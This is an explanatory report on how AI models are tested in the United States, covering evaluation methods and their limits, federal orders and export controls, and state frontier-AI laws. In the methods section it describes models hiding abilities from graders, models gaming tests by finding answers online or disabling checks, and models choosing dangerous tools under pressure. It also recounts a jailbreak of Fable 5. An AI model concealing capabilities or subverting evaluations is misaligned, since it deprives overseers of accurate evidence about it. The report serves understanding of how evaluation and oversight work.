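# AI model testing in the United States: what the law requires, what companies do, and how sound the tests are

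## What is an AI model test, and what can it show?

An AI model test, which researchers usually call an evaluation, is a procedure in which a person or a program gives an AI model tasks, records what the model does and scores the record against a stated criterion. The models that concern American law and policy are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and, with suitable tools, take actions on a computer. Their behaviour comes from a training process that adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model's output fits a very large body of examples, not from instructions written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Because of this, most knowledge of a model's behaviour comes from trying it out.

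Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test their models before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. Universities, nonprofit groups and private firms also test models, as does the US government through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies and governments partly base decisions about releasing a model on the results.

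### The model and the product

Customers usually use a system built around one or more models, rather than a model alone. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers may add filters that block harmful requests or answers. They may also add a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. Any of these parts can raise or lower a test result.

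Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. When the company launched an earlier pair in June 2026, a filter passed Fable 5 queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But a tester's questions about dangerous biology would have been among the queries passed on, so the test would have measured the filter and Opus 4.8. Putting the same questions to a version without the filter would have shown what the model knew, but not how well the filter protected the public.

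The difference also affects harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, reports, citing Anthropic's results table, that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Which version of a model to test depends on the risk in question. If thieves might steal the weights, or the developer plans to publish them, testers need to test the model without its safeguards. If the concern is what an ordinary subscriber might do, they need to test the product as sold. The company that hosts the model can also affect the results, since some hosts compress the weights or limit how much text the model can take in. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,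 whose ten members include the United States, therefore advises testers to record who hosted the model and whether the safeguards were on.

### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. LAB-Bench, for instance, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research, covering the scientific literature, reading figures and manipulating DNA sequences. Software can grade the answers, so testers can ask many questions and others can repeat the test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a fixed question set poorly represents real misuse, in which a person tries something, fails and comes back with another question.

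Red teaming comes closer to that. People or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, adapting each attempt to what they have learned. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, each of which made a leading model break its own company's rules. But according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), most exercises stop once the model produces harmful text, and few compare the result with what a determined person could have done with a search engine.

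A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful if it tries or if someone asks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of a higher threshold, at which it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

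Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In *PropensityBench* (2025), researchers gave models access to simulated dangerous tools and counted how often the models used them. OpenAI's o3 did so in 2.2% of cases under standard conditions and o4-mini in 7.8%, but under pressure the rates for models like these rose as high as 59.3%. Tendencies can also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four tendencies, including risk aversion and making claims about things the model doesn't know, and found that they led to predictable differences in results between models of similar ability.

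A safeguard test is meant to show whether refusals, filters and monitoring actually stop misuse. Testers often do this by red teaming, a method that can also be used to test other things. A jailbreak is an input that gets round a model's safeguards. In the same system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

The most expensive kind of test is the uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025, attempting five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet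 plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A model that completes a task under controlled conditions can do that task. Failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a lack of ability, a poor prompt, the absence of a tool the model needed or a run the tester stopped too early. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it), and notes that a lapse in performance does not imply a lack of competence.

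Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that differences in elicitation changed results on some multi-step tasks that use tools much more than differences between model versions did. When a developer finds that its model cannot do something, the test therefore shows only that the model could not do it with the developer's own prompts, tools and computing budget. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls such a result a lower bound on ability, which an outsider with better software or more computing power may later exceed.

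*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur 2026) quantifies how much more a harmful finding shows than a clean result. One reproduced finding multiplies the odds that a model can produce a given harmful output, under some method of asking, by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the test reports the output falsely. If ε is 1 in 100, the odds rise a hundredfold. A run that finds nothing barely changes the odds when the output is rare, however many prompts the tester used, because a capable model would nearly always have produced the same result. Clean results are still useful for ruling out common harms, since a long run without a given harm is good evidence that the model rarely produces it in response to that set of prompts. The section "How certain is a test result?" covers how long the run must be. Even a long clean run does not settle what the model could do for someone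 who asked differently.

Trying harder to elicit a model's abilities narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that a grader can judge only the differences it can perceive. A model that draws finer distinctions than its grader does can ignore them and answer as a weaker model would. A model that draws coarser distinctions can't hide this, because it must give the same reply to two inputs that look identical to it, and thorough testing will expose the failure. Behaviour alone can therefore show that a model can draw certain distinctions, but not that it can't draw finer ones. Anyone who infers from behaviour that an ability is absent must assume that the model cooperated. The idealised proof treats the model as a fixed rule that maps inputs to replies, and it leaves open whether a real model could compute the disguise. It therefore shows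 that concealment is possible in principle, but not how often it happens.

Successes need checking too. Models have scored well by searching for the answers online or by disabling the checks that would have caught a failure, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to look for both. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that training tasks may closely resemble the test tasks, in which case a high score may not carry over to other tasks. Even a genuine success shows only that a model can do a task, not that it will do so reliably. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and repeatedly found systems that had strong benchmark scores but were unreliable in use.

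Because of this asymmetry, tests can more easily support a company's claim that its model is useful than a claim that it is safe. Showing that a model is useful means showing that it can do something, which tests do well. Showing that it is safe usually means showing that it cannot help with a weapon, for example, or that nobody can get past its filter. No test can prove that outright, and how strongly a test supports it depends on how well the testers designed and ran it.

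### Four standards of a sound test

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. The trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest public experiment of its type, helps show what the developer would need to support that claim.

Validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure and how well its result holds outside the test. Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, but those benchmarks consist largely of questions that experts wrote in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to notice when an answer is wrong, work out what to ask next and keep cells alive by hand. In the laboratory trial, the models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Benchmark scores alone would probably have overstated how much the models helped. *LLM Novice Uplift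 on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written and coding tasks, and for the same reason it cannot replace a laboratory trial. The laboratory trial also left out parts of the work, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not combine their separate tasks into one process.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test would give the same answer. The trial was weak on this measure, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order of the two groups. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95%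 range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A developer would therefore be wrong to cite the headline figures as proof that AI did not help.

Coverage is how closely what the testers tried matches what the claim is about. The participants were mostly undergraduates, the tasks modelled one workflow, and the models dated from mid-2025 and had no specialised biology tools. Four in ten of the people with AI never uploaded an image, so more practised users might have got more help from it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result is also out of date, because the model that Anthropic judged able to give meaningful help with a known weapon came out about a year after the trial ended.

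A test is independent to the extent that the testers are separate from anyone who gains from a particular result. A research organisation called Active Site led the trial, registered the main outcome in advance and had staff grade samples without knowing which group had produced them. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The funders had no authority over the design, though they advised on parts of it, and two of them each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. These ties are modest compared with the usual arrangement, in which the developer chooses the test, decides how much effort to put into it and writes up the result. However, outside testers often get limited access to a model, so they may draw out less of what it can do than the developer could.

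### Four degrees of obligation

A developer may run such a test voluntarily or because the law requires it, and accounts of American AI policy often blur the difference. Under a binding duty to test, a developer breaks the law by skipping the test, even if no one is harmed. A statute that barred a developer from releasing a model before completing a novice trial would create such a duty.

A binding duty to disclose is a lighter burden. The developer must publish certain facts about its risks, methods or results so that the public can judge them. A company could comply by truthfully reporting that it relied on an inexpensive multiple-choice benchmark. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk.

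Official guidance describes what a government body considers good practice, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of such guidance in January 2026. NIST made adoption voluntary and acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot serve every testing purpose. Guidance can still gain legal force if a statute or contract later refers to it.

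Under a voluntary agreement, a company consents to testing that no law requires. CAISI has evaluated frontier models through voluntary partnerships with leading American AI organisations. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

One test can fall under several of these headings. A developer might voluntarily run a biology evaluation, follow NIST's draft in designing it, and give CAISI early access under an agreement, while state law requires it only to publish a summary.

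## Does federal law require AI developers to test their models?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to test them before release. An order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required the largest developers to give the government the results of certain tests. Since then, federal policy has relied on voluntary arrangements. The government can still stop a release by other means. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both from all customers.

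Most federal policy on testing has come through executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. An executive order cannot impose duties on a private company unless it relies on a power Congress has granted in a statute. A later president can also revoke it in a day.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. To reach private developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". Until the department set its own definition, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

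Companies had to report to the government, but not to the public, on their training runs, how they protected the model's weights and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on red teaming, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Under that wording, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report, so the rule was closer to a duty to disclose than a duty to test.

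President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that NIST also had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for reporting the results publicly.

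### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. Much of it concerns defending computer networks. Section 2, for example, directs agencies to protect federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and patch software flaws together.

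Section 3, which covers testing, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a benchmark and a voluntary framework.

Section 3(a) covers the benchmark, a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies must also set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

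The label therefore depends on hacking ability, whereas the state laws on frontier models go by the computing power used in training. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not get the federal label. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks resemble real attacks or how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's full ability. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

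Under section 3(b), the agencies had to design the framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help the government choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

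Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government access for only a weekend and still meet the order's terms. The period ends with the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no interval between that and release to the public. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), earlier drafts set 90 days. The final text doesn't require the government to run any particular test while it has access, or the developer to act on what the government finds.

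Because the threshold is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary arrangement could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short. It also points out that the order relies on existing budgets and does not settle who will do the technical work of building the benchmark.

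Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but they keep any power they hold under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue on the basis of section 3(c) alone.

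### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, and before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could access them.

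Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer that evening, although the letter did not forbid it to serve Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company saw no other way to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

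Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By Anthropic's account, the method essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

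Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to red-team Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic reported that none of these testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Those tests gave the company no legal protection. No federal rule specified how well a model's safeguards had to work, so neither side could cite a standard that Fable had met or missed.

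The dispute was largely about what one finding proved. Showing that a jailbreak adds to the danger requires a comparison with other models. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would halt all new frontier releases if the same standard applied to every developer. The company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it supported a power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

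The legal basis for the letter was also contested. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published before the letter was public, identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely authority. The Commerce Department had often used "is informed" letters to restrict semiconductor sales to particular customers in China, but never to bar every foreign national from a product. In May 2025 the department had announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on AI exports because the rule would have stifled innovation.

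After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, the Harvard Law Review's blog ran an essay on whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad types a prompt and gets a reply. If it doesn't, the department has much less power over hosted models than it assumed in the letter. Two days later, Rep. Liccardo's office called the action a significant new use of export-control powers in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). In July, the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

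The department first dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the June order as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls. In the announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

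On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, which it had planned to release to everyone, but gave access only to a small group of partners. The company said that the government had asked it to limit access and that it had shared the partners' names with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and includes OpenAI's statements.

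In practice, the government has used a legal order to interrupt access to two models already on the market, and it has delayed the general release of a third through a request.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House did not publish it. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest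 companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

That second complaint has some merit even though the framework is voluntary. A small developer that wants to cooperate needs to know what the government will ask for, how it will protect the model's weights and how long the review is likely to take. The order provides for confidentiality and security protections but leaves the details to the framework.

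Another criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), is that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a given model meets it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, for example, the same office would keep clearing models that were good at it.

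The order is less definite about who applies the threshold than this criticism suggests. Section 3(a) has the NSA director determine the threshold, while section 3(b) has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model meets it. The published text doesn't name the official who answers. The director must also consult several other officials, though none of them has a veto. But the central objection stands whichever official applies the threshold, because the order doesn't require a separate body to check the benchmark or its results.

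The federation proposes that the Defense Department have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already hold defence contracts, have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint them. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", since the order contains none.

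### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes the document as a one-page voluntary pledge.

The companies committed to four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase that has no legal effect. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law.

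The accord gave no dates. The job of carrying it out passed to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and so has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

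The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but did not say what would happen to a company that was late. At its first meeting, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The report's scope is wider than that of the order, which deals only with hacking.

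On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines, which it had agreed with the six companies. Stan's later report, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over "model safety" |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
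| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board, which will check compliance |

None of these items is a commitment to run a particular test, so a company could meet all five deadlines without changing how it evaluates a model before release. The list does not define "model safety" or specify which risks the internal team must watch, what the auditor should examine, or whether the public will see the findings. Companies also write their own minimum standards, so one company's could be much weaker than another's.

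Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so some auditors may start work with no finished standards to check against. As Stan notes, there is no deadline for completing an audit. The section "What do outside evaluators and auditors add?" covers what an auditor could verify once the standards exist.

### Does the government now approve releases?

Some critics say the federal government now approves models before release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argued in August that Trump had promised never to license models but was now approving them one by one. It called the June export controls a stark contradiction of section 3(c).

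The text of Executive Order 14409 does not support that description. Every step in section 3(b) is optional for developers, so a developer that stays out of the framework breaks no rule. No clause lets an official refuse a release or extend the 30 days. The coalition wrote to Trump in September that the framework carries "the power to deny or restrict access" for the public, but the order grants no such power. The unpublished framework might include requests that go beyond the order, but section 3 could not make them binding.

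The export controls did not breach section 3(c) either, because Lutnick acted under a different law. But they were somewhat at odds with an order from ten days earlier that had praised the administration for cutting "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers.

Officials' actions in June and July were closer to approval. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World. OpenAI held back a general launch until the administration agreed to it. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible because the events were only two weeks apart, but OpenAI's statements mention only the government's request.

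Anthropic's case may also be a poor guide to how the government would treat other companies. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the two sides then fought in court. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. The GPT-5.6 delay is better evidence of a general practice because the company involved had no comparable dispute with the government, but it is only one case, and the company consented to the delay.

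The evidence suggests that the government can intervene when it chooses, through export law or by an informal request that a company may not feel free to refuse. This system is weaker and less predictable than one in which every model needs approval. A licensing law would normally state what an applicant has to show. But Commerce named no test that Fable 5 had to pass, and the benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is classified, so developers cannot look up a test result that would protect them from a letter like the one Anthropic received.

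## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

Three states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but none of the laws requires a specific test or a minimum score. Each requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under that plan. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from January 2028.

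The three laws share most of their wording. They all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

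This definition excludes bad medical advice given to a million people, because the harm would come from many separate incidents and from none of the listed kinds of conduct. It also excludes a model's answer if the same information was already public in much the same form.

### Duties to act and duties to disclose

The main duty to act concerns the plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a legal database's copy of the act, lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the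 new version and a justification within 30 days.

The other main duties concern disclosure. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains this information is enough. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also publish a report, but it need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, not test results.

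The transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to others, so a model used only by the company's own employees doesn't require one. For internal use, large developers must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count, so developers can test for such behaviour without having to report each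 instance they find.

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences between the New York and California laws "minor but meaningful". The table compares all three states' laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
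| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

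In the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, the duty to have a framework also starts in January 2028. The delay matters little because any company large enough to be covered in Illinois will probably already need one for California.

### Who chooses the test?

The developer sets its own thresholds and decides which assessments to run. Its framework must describe "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities, and its transparency report must summarise the assessments it conducted under that framework. None of the three laws defines "assessment". A large laboratory trial or a multiple-choice benchmark would qualify, and a company could argue that a written analysis by its own staff was enough.

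In effect, the laws require developers to assess their models in some way but let them choose the method. A developer must describe how it assesses its models against its thresholds and report the results at each release, so one that did no assessments would have trouble complying.

The three states do not require a developer to act on a bad test result in any particular way. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but no clause bars a release. A company breaks the law by releasing a dangerous model only if its framework promised to hold that model back or if it misled people about the risk. The states also do not require outside testing. A company must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can report that it used none if that is true.

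New York comes closest to making developers ask permission. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the scheme's running costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The state office can prescribe the form and ask for more information, but the act does not make filing depend on a test result.

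New York may yet require more detail about testing. Its framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act. The department could use that power to specify how much detail developers must give about testing. It is unclear whether it could also prescribe a test, since the act itself does not. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, identifies the required level of detail as one of the decisions California still has to make.

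### A weak promise, kept

A large developer's framework could cover all ten subjects but commit the company to very little. For example, the company could promise to assess biological risk by giving each new model 200 multiple-choice questions, to have the chief executive review any score above 95% before release, and to use outside evaluators "where appropriate".

Its next model scores 88%. The company publishes a system card with the score, notes that no outside evaluator took part, and releases the model. On a plain reading of SB 53, it has complied, because it wrote a framework, followed it and truthfully summarised the result. But the test provides little evidence about whether a novice could use the model to make a pathogen.

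If the model after that scores 97%, the chief executive can look at the result and approve the release. The company could also raise the threshold to 99% if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 sets no standard for how good the reasons must be.

A competitor might promise in its framework to run a controlled laboratory trial before every release. If it falls behind schedule and releases a model after a trial with half the planned participants, it has failed to comply with its own framework and faces a penalty, even though it knows far more about its model than the first company does. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both companies to promise less.

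The laws limit what the first company can claim. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The company may report that its model scored 88%. If it also announces that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the attorney general could argue that no reasonable person would draw that conclusion from 200 multiple-choice questions. This clause is the state's best means of challenging a poor test, but it works only against companies that overstate what the test showed.

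Publication may also put pressure on the first company, because customers, journalists and rivals can see how little it promised. California's legislature found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 made those promises enforceable. The section "What do companies test before release, and which risks do they leave out?" covers how demanding those promises are in practice.

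### What legislators took out

Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly (2025), he agreed that safety protocols were necessary but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

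Even so, the light-touch bill originally went further on testing. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects official summaries of successive drafts, shows that one version would have required large developers to describe "in specific detail" their testing procedures for catastrophic risk. From 2030, it would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether they had substantially complied with their own safety protocols. Legislators dropped the audit first. They then replaced the testing clause with the present duty to describe an "approach", apparently in the amendments that the California Legislature dates to 5 September 2025.

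The testing clause would have let outsiders judge the tests companies ran, though it would not have required better ones. For example, outsiders could have seen whether a model had the tools a real attacker would use, which a summary of results need not include.

New York dropped more of its planned requirements. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. It also barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties or very large losses. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state had initially passed a yearly audit requirement too.

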